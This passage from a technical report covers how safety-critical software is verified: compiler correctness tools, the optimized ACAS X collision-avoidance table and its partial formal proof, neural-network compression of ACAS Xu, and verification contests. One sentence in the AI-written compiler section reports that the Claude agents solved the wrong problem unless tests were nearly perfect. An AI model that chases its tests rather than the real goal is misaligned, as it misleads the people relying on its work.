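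| Finished controller | Tests in a simulator, then on a real engine |

For every such tool, MTU also asked whether the developers had followed a structured process and whether users had a good record with it, so process evidence still played a part.

The nuclear regulators' common position now requires further review of a compiler's output for reactor safety systems unless the developer provides special justification. That justification must include evidence that the compiler accepts only valid input and preserves its meaning throughout compilation. The rule applies to any compiler, however it optimizes, and the finished software must still pass tests on the hardware that will run it.

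### Checking a single optimization

Few compilers will ever have a correctness proof like CompCert's. Engineers can instead check each translation after it happens, a method called translation validation.

A compiler that simplifies (x\*2)/2 to x can change a program's result, even though the two expressions are always equal in ordinary arithmetic. For example, x might be an 8-bit unsigned number, which runs from 0 to 255 and then wraps around to 0. If x is 200, doubling gives 400, which wraps around to 144, and half of that is 72, but the simplified program returns 200. Tests with x up to 127 all pass, because doubling gives at most 254.

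| Step | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| x | 11001000 | 200 |
| x\*2 | 10010000 | 144 |
| (x\*2)/2 | 01001000 | 72 |

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that finds such errors in LLVM, a compiler that many programming languages use. The tool translates the original and optimized versions of a function into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. In this example, the formula is true when the two versions give different answers for the same x.

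The solver can treat x as eight unknown bits, b7 down to b0, instead of trying all 256 values. Doubling shifts the bits one place to the left and loses b7, and halving shifts them back and puts a 0 in the empty place. The original therefore returns 0, b6, b5 and so on, while the simplified version returns b7, b6, b5 and so on. They differ exactly when b7 is 1, which means x is 128 or more. The solver reports one of these values as a counterexample.

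If the compiler had instead simplified the expression to "x with its top bit set to 0", no value would satisfy the formula, and the solver would have proved the change correct for every input. The same reasoning works for 64-bit numbers, which are too numerous to test one by one. At that size, the faulty version fails only for values of about 9.2 quintillion or more, so a test suite of everyday values would miss the error.

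In LLVM's internal language, a calculation can also be marked as never overflowing. If the multiplication in the example were marked this way, the original would have no meaningful result for inputs of 128 or more, and simplifying it to x would be correct. Alive2 therefore checks for refinement, which is slightly looser than equality. The optimized function may do only what the original could have done, but it may return any result where the original left the result open. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that the tool either proves refinement or shows inputs for which refinement fails.

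Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 over the tests that LLVM's developers use to check their own compiler. They reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which the developers had fixed by publication. Some were ordinary programming mistakes, and others arose because the English description of LLVM's internal language was vague. One interaction between two of the language's features had at least five possible meanings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. Lopes and colleagues had to get the developers to agree on a meaning before anyone could tell which parts were wrong. They also contributed eight corrections to the language's reference document.

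Alive2 provides weaker evidence than CompCert's theorem. It checks loops only up to a fixed number of iterations and runs under time and memory limits, so it can miss bugs. It can help a compiler team catch mistakes early, but a level A project could not rely on it alone.

### Compilers written by language models

Language models have started to do compiler work. In 2025 AlphaEvolve improved code that a compiler had already optimized, and in February 2026 a team of AI agents wrote an entire compiler. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler's 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

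Carlini evaluated the agents' work using test suites and a trusted reference, the established compiler GCC. When the agents got stuck compiling Linux, he had a script compile most of the system with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the new compiler had mishandled some of the selected files, and the agents could narrow down which ones. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem.

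In early random testing, the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from a similar tool, YARPGen. Regehr then ran YARPGen in a loop, cut each failing program down to a few lines and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex fix the bug. After 11 fixes, the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and none of about 200,000 Csmith programs.

By the testing formula given earlier, 200,000 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the compiler miscompiles fewer than about 1 in 43,000 such programs. The Csmith result is more convincing, because the fixes were all responses to failures YARPGen found. But both tools generate programs that use only part of the C language, and Regehr has no doubt that more bugs lie outside that part. Asked in effect whether the fixes were good in any sense beyond seeming to work, he wrote that he did not know and did not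 care to try to understand the compiler.

Several of the 11 bugs resembled the faulty simplification of (x\*2)/2. The compiler had replaced 64-bit calculations with 32-bit ones that gave the same answer for most values but not all. A translation validator is designed to catch this kind of error. However, Alive2 works only on LLVM's internal language, so someone would have to build an equivalent for the new compiler.

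For now, a builder of safety-critical software would gain nothing by using the AI-written compiler. Even with its optimizations on, the code it generates is less efficient than GCC's with optimizations off. This is probably a poor guide to what later models can do, since Carlini found that earlier versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler.

### What the older practice limited

In principle, the older practice restricted compiler optimization only when the result had not been verified. Airbus gave up optimization because it could not verify the result, and the nuclear regulators make an exception for a compiler that has been shown to preserve the program's meaning. MTU and the ATR project got approval for optimized code once they could supply that evidence.

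For many years, though, no compiler on the market came with such a proof, so in practice the precaution also limited performance. MTU's figures imply that its controller used to need about 39% more worst-case processor time than it does now. Compilers often turned out to have bugs, mostly in their optimizers, so accepting slower code seems reasonable for an engine that has to start when a reactor loses power. Continuing to accept it after CompCert became available would have been harder to justify.

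Some of the limit remains because CompCert optimizes cautiously. In 2018 it still lacked the standard techniques for speeding up loops. *Certified Translation in TXS Core* (Kreckel and Bérard, 2026) reports a more specific weakness at Framatome, a nuclear supplier that uses CompCert for its reactor control platform. The platform's software contains long runs of instructions, sometimes thousands, that each copy a few bytes. CompCert's machine code for these was about twice the size of GCC's and took about twice as long to run.

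Kreckel and Bérard added an optimization to CompCert instead of switching to GCC. It merges neighboring copies into larger ones and comes with a proof that it preserves the program's meaning. On software from a real reactor protection system, the affected code became 1.9 times smaller and faster, matching GCC. The change also replaced a complicated part of CompCert that the proof did not cover with a much simpler one, so engineers now have to take less of the compiler on trust.

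## Aircraft collision-avoidance logic computed by optimization

Nobody can write down the right advice for every possible encounter between two aircraft, so engineers can't check collision-avoidance logic against a reference the way they can check a compiler's output against the program it translated. For decades, they approximated the right advice with handwritten rules. The FAA then funded a replacement in which a computer works out the advice in advance and stores it in a table with millions of entries. Regulators in the United States and Europe have accepted this design, although no airliner was using it as of mid-2026.

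### Why the old rules were hard to change

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a backup in case air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout both fail. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and gives two kinds of warning. A traffic alert prompts the pilots to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory gives them a maneuver to avoid it, such as climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, and takes priority over a controller's instructions.

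*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS chooses an advisory. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to check whether the aircraft will come too close. If so, it calculates what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and then either climbed or descended. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical space, and then the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives enough separation.

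Real encounters are more complicated than this, so engineers added many more rules. Some deal with unreliable sensor readings, and others set out when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply.

However, the rules interacted so much that engineers struggled to predict how changing one would affect collision risk and the number of alerts. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, even though it made only a few changes.

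Growing traffic was making changes more urgent. More than 80% of TCAS advisories in the United States occurred during normal operations. About half came when an aircraft flying on instruments passed 500 feet above or below one flying visually, which is a normal separation. Pilots who hear many unnecessary warnings may stop trusting them.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

Formal research on the replacement, ACAS X, began in 2009. The airliner version is ACAS Xa. Engineers write a model of how encounters unfold and a list of penalties, and a computer finds the advice with the lowest expected total penalty.

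The model represents an encounter with five quantities: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are close horizontally, and the previous advisory. From one moment to the next, the other aircraft may accelerate up or down at random, and the pilot's response time may vary.

The largest penalty is for a near midair collision, when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries smaller penalties.

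Dynamic programming then works backward from the moment of closest approach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. In one state, the chance of a near-collision is 3% with no advisory and 0.5% with a climb advisory. The expected penalty is 30 with no advisory and 10 + 5 = 15 with the climb advisory. The climb advisory is therefore better, and the state is assigned a penalty of 15.

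One second earlier, the aircraft might be in a state with a 20% chance of leading to this one and an 80% chance of leading to safety. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 15 = 3, which is less than the penalty of 10 for an immediate advisory, so waiting is better. The computer repeats this calculation for every state and stores the expected penalty of each action.

Optimized logic can differ from what a person would write. In a simplified example by Katz and colleagues, the best policy gives no advisory when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it, because an advisory would add a penalty and achieve nothing. A person writing rules might well have told the pilot to try anyway. The policy also waits when two level aircraft are at almost the same height but still some distance apart, because it will soon be clearer which one will end up higher.

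The sensors cannot measure the other aircraft's position exactly. ACAS X therefore keeps a set of possible states with a probability for each, averages the stored costs over them, and chooses the action with the lowest average. It interpolates for states between table points. It also adds some costs during the flight, for example to avoid advising a descent close to the ground.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) studied a version that used two tables in succession. One had 698,819 interpolation points, the number of combinations of 187 angles, 37 speeds and 101 distances. It was apparently used to estimate the time left before the aircraft were close horizontally. The other had 38,053,125 points and covered heights, vertical speeds and earlier advisories.

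### Tuning the costs

People chose the costs used to compute the table entries, and their first choices worked badly. Holland and colleagues describe nine versions over 15 months. The first reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, its advisories changed direction ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict, which would have bewildered the pilots.

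This version still had a substantially lower overall collision risk than TCAS, so a team that looked only at the main safety score would have missed the problem. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. By the ninth version, reversals were about two-thirds less common than with TCAS.

The main safety measure was the risk ratio, the chance of a near-collision with the system divided by the chance without it. Over millions of simulated encounters, the ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, which is 59% lower. Holland and colleagues give the reduction in alerts as 59% in one place and 50% in another. Advisories that required a disruptive climb or descent fell by 28%.

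ACAS X itself caused more than half of the near-collisions that remained when it was in use, by issuing advisories that turned safe encounters into dangerous ones. These near-collisions made up 0.81 percentage points of the 1.48%. The figure for TCAS was 1.62 points, so ACAS X was better by this measure too.

The simulated encounters came from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. This model was more detailed than the one used in the optimization, so the search could not simply exploit errors in its own model. The engineers also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory. But they adjusted the optimization's penalties after each round based on the results, so the final scores came from tests that had already influenced the design.

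Later estimates of the safety gain were smaller. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% over TCAS and reduced alerts by 65%. The two safety figures are not directly comparable, because the studies may have used different encounters and the design had changed since 2013, but the lower one is probably a better guide to the finished system.

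Flight tests found problems that the simulations missed. According to Katz and colleagues, the team flew 279 scripted encounters and later flew ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months. The scripted flights exposed several performance issues, and the longer trial led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft. These tests were far too small to measure collision risk. Even if all 279 encounters had gone perfectly, we could conclude from the testing formula given earlier, with 99% confidence, only that fewer than about 1.6% of such encounters go wrong.

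### Proving where an advisory is safe

Simulations estimate how often a system fails, but they can miss situations where it gives bad advice. Jeannin and colleagues, who worked with the ACAS X developers, looked for these situations with formal verification. They worked out the conditions under which each advisory is safe and compared the system's whole table with those conditions. They could not prove that the system always prevents near-collisions, because sometimes the aircraft are already too close for any maneuver to help.

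They began with the equations of motion. In their model, the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. The aircraft with ACAS X also flies straight as seen from above, but it can climb or descend. After an advisory, its pilot reacts after a delay, then accelerates toward the advised vertical speed at a minimum rate, usually g/4, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

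A near-collision occurs if an intruder enters a puck-shaped zone centered on the aircraft, with a radius of 500 feet and extending 100 feet above and below. For a climb advisory, Jeannin and colleagues traced this puck along the slowest climb that complies. Any pilot who complies will be on or above that path, so an intruder that stays below the traced puck, or passes to one side of it, cannot enter the puck around the actual aircraft. The safe region for the advisory is the set of starting positions from which this holds.

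They proved this with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof treats the delay, the acceleration and the size of the puck as variables, so engineers can reuse it when these values or the table change.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Assume a five-second delay and an acceleration of g/4, about 8.04 feet per second squared.

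| Stage | Time | Height gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot reacts | 5 s | 0 ft |
| Aircraft accelerates to 25 ft/s | 25 / 8.04 = 3.1 s | 25² / (2 × 8.04) = 39 ft |
| Aircraft climbs steadily | 61 / 25 = 2.4 s | 61 ft |
| Total | about 10.6 s | 100 ft |

The aircraft must gain the 100 feet before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. If they approach each other at 800 feet per second (about 470 knots), the advisory has to come when they are at least 8,900 feet (about 1.5 nautical miles) apart.

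This calculation assumes that the aircraft stays level while the pilot reacts. Jeannin and colleagues allowed for a worse case, in which the pilot accelerates at up to g/3 in the wrong direction during the delay. In five seconds the aircraft could drop 134 feet and be descending at 54 feet per second. It would then need about 30 seconds from the advisory to be sure of passing 100 feet above the intruder, or about 17 seconds if the delay were three seconds. Holland and colleagues show TCAS alerting roughly 26 seconds before two level aircraft meet head-on, and ACAS X alerting later still. A guarantee against the five-second worst case would therefore have required earlier alerts.

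### Comparing the whole table

Once the safe regions were established, checking a table point took only simple arithmetic. Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 grid points, one for each combination of angle, closing speed, distance, height difference, the two vertical speeds and the state of the current advisory. The only advisory they left out was a recently added one for encounters with several intruders. In the main run, they assumed a three-second delay and the worst case just described.

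They found that 97.7% of the points were "safe or unresolvable", meaning that either the table's advisory was provably safe or no advisory was. The share of provably safe points alone is therefore at most 97.7%. At the other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, the table's advice could lead to a near-collision although a provably safe alternative existed. When they assumed that the pilot reacted immediately, the shares were 97.6% and 2.4%.

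The individual counterexamples are more informative than these percentages, which do not measure how often ACAS X would give bad advice in flight. Many table points describe encounters that almost never happen, and the points are closer together around dangerous heights.

In one of them, an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft, 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. The horizontal distance between them is shrinking by 180 feet per second, so they will pass each other in about 22 seconds. If neither changes course, each will have moved about 1,111 feet vertically by then, and the airliner will pass more than 1,000 feet above the other aircraft.

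The table's advice was "do not climb". Without it, the two aircraft would have crossed safely. A pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining 155 feet. The intruder descends to 89 feet above the airliner's starting height and passes 67 feet below the airliner, a near-collision.

Jeannin's team and the developers traced this mainly to errors in how the table estimated the time until the aircraft were close horizontally, so the developers began improving those estimates. Other counterexamples involved missing advice. In one, an intruder was 1,000 feet overhead and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, but the table gave no advisory. If the pilot started climbing, an advisory one second later could come too late.

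The counterexamples also gave the developers difficult cases to simulate. Jeannin and colleagues suggested building the safe regions into ACAS X itself, either by heavily penalizing unproven advisories or by checking each advisory in flight and replacing it if necessary. The second option would be a runtime monitor. In 2015 they were still discussing these ideas with the developers.

### The limits of the proof

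Some of the assumptions made the check too strict. It rejected any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, although ACAS X can issue a new one every second. In many of the counterexamples, the system would have corrected its advice later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore extended the proof to accept an advisory if a later one can still make the encounter safe.

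Other assumptions made the check too lenient. Real intruders turn and change their vertical speed, and may have a collision-avoidance system of their own. The proof also assumes perfect knowledge of the positions and speeds of both aircraft, but the real system works from noisy measurements. The comparison left out the penalties that ACAS X adds during flight.

The comparison also examined only the points stored in the table. Interpolation between those points can produce an advisory that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points. The safe regions also apply between points, but checking all of those areas is a much harder calculation, which Jeannin and colleagues had only begun to work on in 2015. Their result is therefore far from a proof that ACAS X is safe. It was mainly useful for finding errors that earlier tuning and simulation had left in the table.

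### From a table to the DO-385 standard

RTCA, a US organization that writes aviation standards, started work on a standard for ACAS Xa in 2013. Its committees include regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions for pilots and controllers. The developers regularly reported safety and alert results to the committees, and outside groups ran their own evaluations. RTCA completed the standard, DO-385, in 2018. The current edition is DO-385A.

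The standard contains the collision-avoidance logic, written in the programming language Julia. For ACAS X, manufacturers mainly program lookups in a table they receive, whereas for TCAS they had to translate complicated rules into their own code. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE (2023), notes that the algorithm description lets manufacturers choose their programming language and hardware while ensuring that the system gives the intended output.

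Before a manufacturer's unit can go into service, it must meet the performance and test requirements in the standard, as adopted by the FAA in its order TSO-C219. The manufacturer must also show that the unit works properly once installed in a particular type of aircraft.

According to Maggard's FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a missing or incorrect resolution advisory is a hazardous failure, one class below catastrophic. Software that could cause such a failure without warning the crew must therefore meet level B of DO-178C, the second-strictest level of development assurance. The FAA accepts a higher probability of failure than is usual for that level because pilots and controllers may still prevent a collision.

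### Approved but not in use

The FAA's order took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added ACAS Xa to the international aviation standards from November 2022. But Maggard reported that by September 2023 no manufacturer had applied for approval of an ACAS Xa unit.

The NTSB explains that Europe did not yet recognize the new standard, and that Boeing and Airbus would not install a system that could not be certified for European airspace. FlightGlobal reports that European rules have allowed either system since March 10, 2025. But airlines still do not have to switch, and manufacturers can keep producing existing TCAS units indefinitely.

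An airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. TCAS worked as designed, but it does not issue resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. The NTSB has since recommended ACAS X for new and existing airliners, and a study of whether it could give advisories at lower altitudes.

In AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), Cam Morast of ACSS, which makes TCAS units, says that current rules require ACAS Xa only on entirely new aircraft types. He expects airliners to start using it between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress intervenes. One bill, the ALERT Act, would create a committee to recommend which aircraft should have to carry it, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*. *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (De Vries, 2026) reports that lawmakers left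 for the August recess without agreeing on a final bill.

None of these sources attributes the delay to the way a computer produced the table. The delay probably causes few additional collisions, because jet airliners have only about one midair collision per 650 million flight hours, as Katz and colleagues estimate. At 75 million flight hours a year, that is about one every nine years. If the 20% safety gain carried over to real collisions, ACAS Xa would prevent roughly one every 40 years. Pilots and controllers would notice fewer unnecessary alerts much sooner.

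### Why regulators could accept the table

DO-385 made the table part of the requirements. A manufacturer does not have to show how people designed the table, because its software only needs to look up the right entries and combine them correctly. Engineers can review and test that software as usual under DO-178C.

This arrangement does not show whether the table gives good advice, since a unit that reproduces it perfectly also repeats its mistakes. The evidence for the advice comes from the simulations, the flight tests and the partial proof. It applies to every unit because the table is fixed before installation and does not change in flight. Thompson's evolved circuit, by contrast, behaved differently on each chip. A fixed table also made the exhaustive comparison possible. Researchers have since tried compressing the tables into neural networks, which have no list of stored entries to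 check.

Regulators could also compare ACAS X with TCAS. The developers required ACAS X to do at least as well on every measure, although advisories that later had to be strengthened ended up 6% more common. They did not have to show that it would fail less than once in a billion hours. The TCAS rules were not very transparent either, since their own engineers had trouble predicting the effect of a change. With ACAS X, engineers could at least see which penalties they had set and plot the resulting advice for any type of encounter.

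Another argument is that ACAS X is only a backup. This is convincing when the system fails to give an advisory, because pilots and controllers can still act, but weaker when the advisory is wrong. Pilots are trained to follow an advisory even if a controller disagrees, and a controller who knows they are responding to one has to stop giving them instructions to keep them apart from other aircraft. Near-collisions that the system causes therefore deserve a stricter limit than the overall risk ratio.

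The case for the table depends heavily on the encounter model, which describes past traffic. Drones and air taxis may behave differently, and a table optimized for past traffic could then give poor advice. Regulators should be able to detect some of these problems in service, because ACAS X, like TCAS, broadcasts a report each time it issues a resolution advisory. They could then have the table recomputed and updated. Reports from ACAS X will only start to accumulate once airlines install it.

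## Neural networks in collision avoidance and the aviation rules for machine learning

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, but its table of turn advisories is too large for the computers already certified for aircraft. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to imitate the table. The networks are now a standard test case for neural-network verification. They are also awkward for Europe's new aviation rules on machine learning, which would treat them differently from the table they copy.

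### Shrinking the table

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with 120 million points. Each point combines the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft are too close in height, and the previous advisory. For each point, the table stores a score for each of five options: no advisory, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

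The first version took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed points where the scores changed smoothly, but more than 2 gigabytes remained. Modern hardware could easily hold this, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version under about 120 megabytes that would run on older computers.

The scores take up most of the space. ACAS Xu needs them because, like the airliner version, it averages scores over several possible positions before it chooses. Storing only the best option would take 3 bits per point, or 45 megabytes in total.

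A neural network can approximate the scores with far fewer numbers. It passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Julian and colleagues trained a network that needed only 2.4 megabytes. Its choice differed from the table's at 2% of the points, and it took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer. They then divided the work among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft are too close in height. These ran slightly faster than the table.

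The first set of small networks had 25% more near-collisions in simulation than the table did. Julian and colleagues found two causes. The table's scores had a sharp jump that a smooth network could not copy well, and the training had ignored some adjustments ACAS Xu makes to the scores during flight. With both problems fixed, the networks had a near-collision rate 1.4% lower than the table's over 10 million simulated encounters. If every encounter counts equally, that is about 1,451 near-collisions instead of 1,472, a difference that could be due to chance. Reversals were still 16% more common than with the table.

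These averages are a poor guide to accuracy in individual states. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks trained on the table agree with it only about 57% to 70% of the time in states that call for a maneuver, depending on the network. They do better in states where no advisory is needed, which raises the overall accuracy.

### Proving something about a tiny network

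Simulations also can't rule out a bad answer somewhere between the inputs they happen to try, but a proof can.

Consider a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two units whose outputs it adds:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method is to work out the range of each unit separately. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to be useful, because both units could reach 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

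Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem:

- If x is 0 or more, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0. So y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is 0 or less, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. So y = −x, which is again at most 1.

These two cases cover infinitely many inputs. If the engineer had instead tried to prove that y never exceeds 0.9, the same method would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

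In the worst case, though, each extra unit doubles the number of cases. One of the small ACAS Xu networks has 300 units, which could mean 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Newer tools avoid many splits by bounding each unit with a sloping line instead of a constant. Here, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x+1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1−x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the result without splitting.

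### What Reluplex found

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool that could verify the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had verified. The tool looks for an input that violates a given property. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, and at first allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property.

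The team checked ten properties:

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the penalty score for "no advisory" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "no advisory" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network always gives an advisory (two properties) | Proved for 42 networks each | 11 hours |
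| With a large height gap, the network never advises a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 network | Timed out |
| With a large height gap and a previous "weak left", the network repeats it or gives no advisory | Refuted for 1 network | 11 hours |
| Four other checks for consistent advice in a particular region | Proved for 1 network each | 89 hours |

In total, the recorded times come to about ten days.

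The refutation for a large height gap revealed a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this problem, and the team planned to retrain the network. They judged the behavior in the 35 other refutations acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. This explanation is plausible, but anyone who drops a requirement because a design failed it should have to justify the decision to an independent reviewer.

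Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep the rounding errors small, but acknowledged that these did not guarantee correct results.

### Verification tools in 2026

Today's tools are much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 186 ACAS Xu queries, which are based on the same ten properties and include the five that Reluplex had failed to finish. Three tools settled every query within the limit of 116 seconds per query, with 139 proofs and 47 refutations, and most answers took a few seconds.

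The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams, and eleven entered in 2026. The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and the judges found no wrong answers.

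How hard a network is to verify depends on the question as well as on the network's size. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about whether small changes to a particular image could change the label assigned by a classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. But the best tool solved only 38 of 60 queries about much smaller image networks, many of them chosen because they were difficult. The results were more encouraging for aviation. Seven tools answered all 62 queries about networks from Collins Aerospace that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last.

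Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one. Judges usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. On 200 queries about small vision networks, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The people who set these queries had removed most of those with counterexamples, so the contest was a poor test of whether ACT's additional proofs were correct.

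Ladner and colleagues want future contests to require proofs that can be checked separately. A regulator could then rely on a proof checker instead of a large verifier that changes every year. Engineers would also have to account for rounding on the onboard computer, since a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for an input very close to a limit.

### From one answer to a whole encounter

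All ten Reluplex properties concern a single answer, but ACAS Xu gives a new answer every second, and each turn the aircraft makes changes the inputs for the next one. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" whenever an intruder was directly ahead would always give an advisory, as two of the properties require. But the aircraft would turn 3 degrees one way and then 3 degrees back, and fly almost straight at the intruder.

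Engineers have to account for the aircraft's motion to prove that an encounter stays safe. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) uses ACAS Xu as its example of this problem. One approach starts with a range of possible positions and finds every advisory the network could give within that range. It then calculates where the aircraft could be a second later, and repeats both steps until the two aircraft have passed each other. Each step usually overestimates the range of positions, much as the simple bounds overestimated y, and the errors can build up until the proof fails.

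Another approach is to find a set of safe states and prove that the system can never leave it in a single step. An aircraft that starts in the set then stays there forever. The 2026 competition had 12 queries of this type, on control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all of them, proving six and refuting six. Whole-encounter proofs are therefore feasible for some small systems. For collision avoidance, such a proof would also need assumptions about how the intruder flies, like those in the partial proof for ACAS X. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with that proof, but left this for future work.

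### Keeping part of the table

An Airbus-led team proposed a way to use the networks without having to prove them safe in every encounter. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* combines them with a "safety net" made up of the parts of the original table that the networks cannot be trusted to match.

The method works because the table gives the same answer throughout a small box around each stored point. For each box, engineers try to prove that the network always chooses the same option as the table. They store the box and its table entry on the aircraft only if they cannot prove this. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a check module that searches the stored boxes for the current state during flight. If it finds a match, it uses the table's answer; otherwise, it uses the network's.

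This makes the table the specification, so the team only has to show that the hybrid agrees with it everywhere. They can do this by equivalence checking, as with compilers, and do not have to explain why the network gives a particular answer. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) uses ACAS Xu to develop a certification argument based on a draft industry standard for machine learning.

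The hybrid repeats any mistakes in the table and gives up any improvement the network might have made. Julian and colleagues describe an encounter in which the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision. The hybrid would treat that earlier alert as an error to correct. Agreement between the network and the table on the best option may also not be enough, because ACAS Xu averages the scores when aircraft positions are uncertain.

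The hybrid also saves space only if the network matches the table almost everywhere. In the original study, which covered turn advisories, the network took more space than the stored part of the table. A network that disagreed with the table in 30% or more of the states that need a maneuver would require a much larger safety net. Binary decision diagrams, an alternative that needs no training, can reproduce the table exactly. They turn it into a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and merge branches that lead to the same answers.

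### European rules for machine learning

Aviation software standards expect developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This doesn't work for a trained network, because none of its roughly 13,000 weights implements a particular requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes machine-learned functions as inferred from data instead of coded from requirements.

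The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules to deal with this. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels according to the role people play:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps people understand a situation or make a decision |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
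| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

An ACAS Xu network that only advised a remote pilot would probably be at Level 1. If the drone followed the network's advice automatically, the network would be at Level 2 or 3.

EASA's main guidance so far is a concept paper. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and applies only to machine learning, including deep neural networks. EASA says Issue 02 is not yet definitive guidance, but companies can use it to prepare for approval. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for ten weeks of comments. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge.

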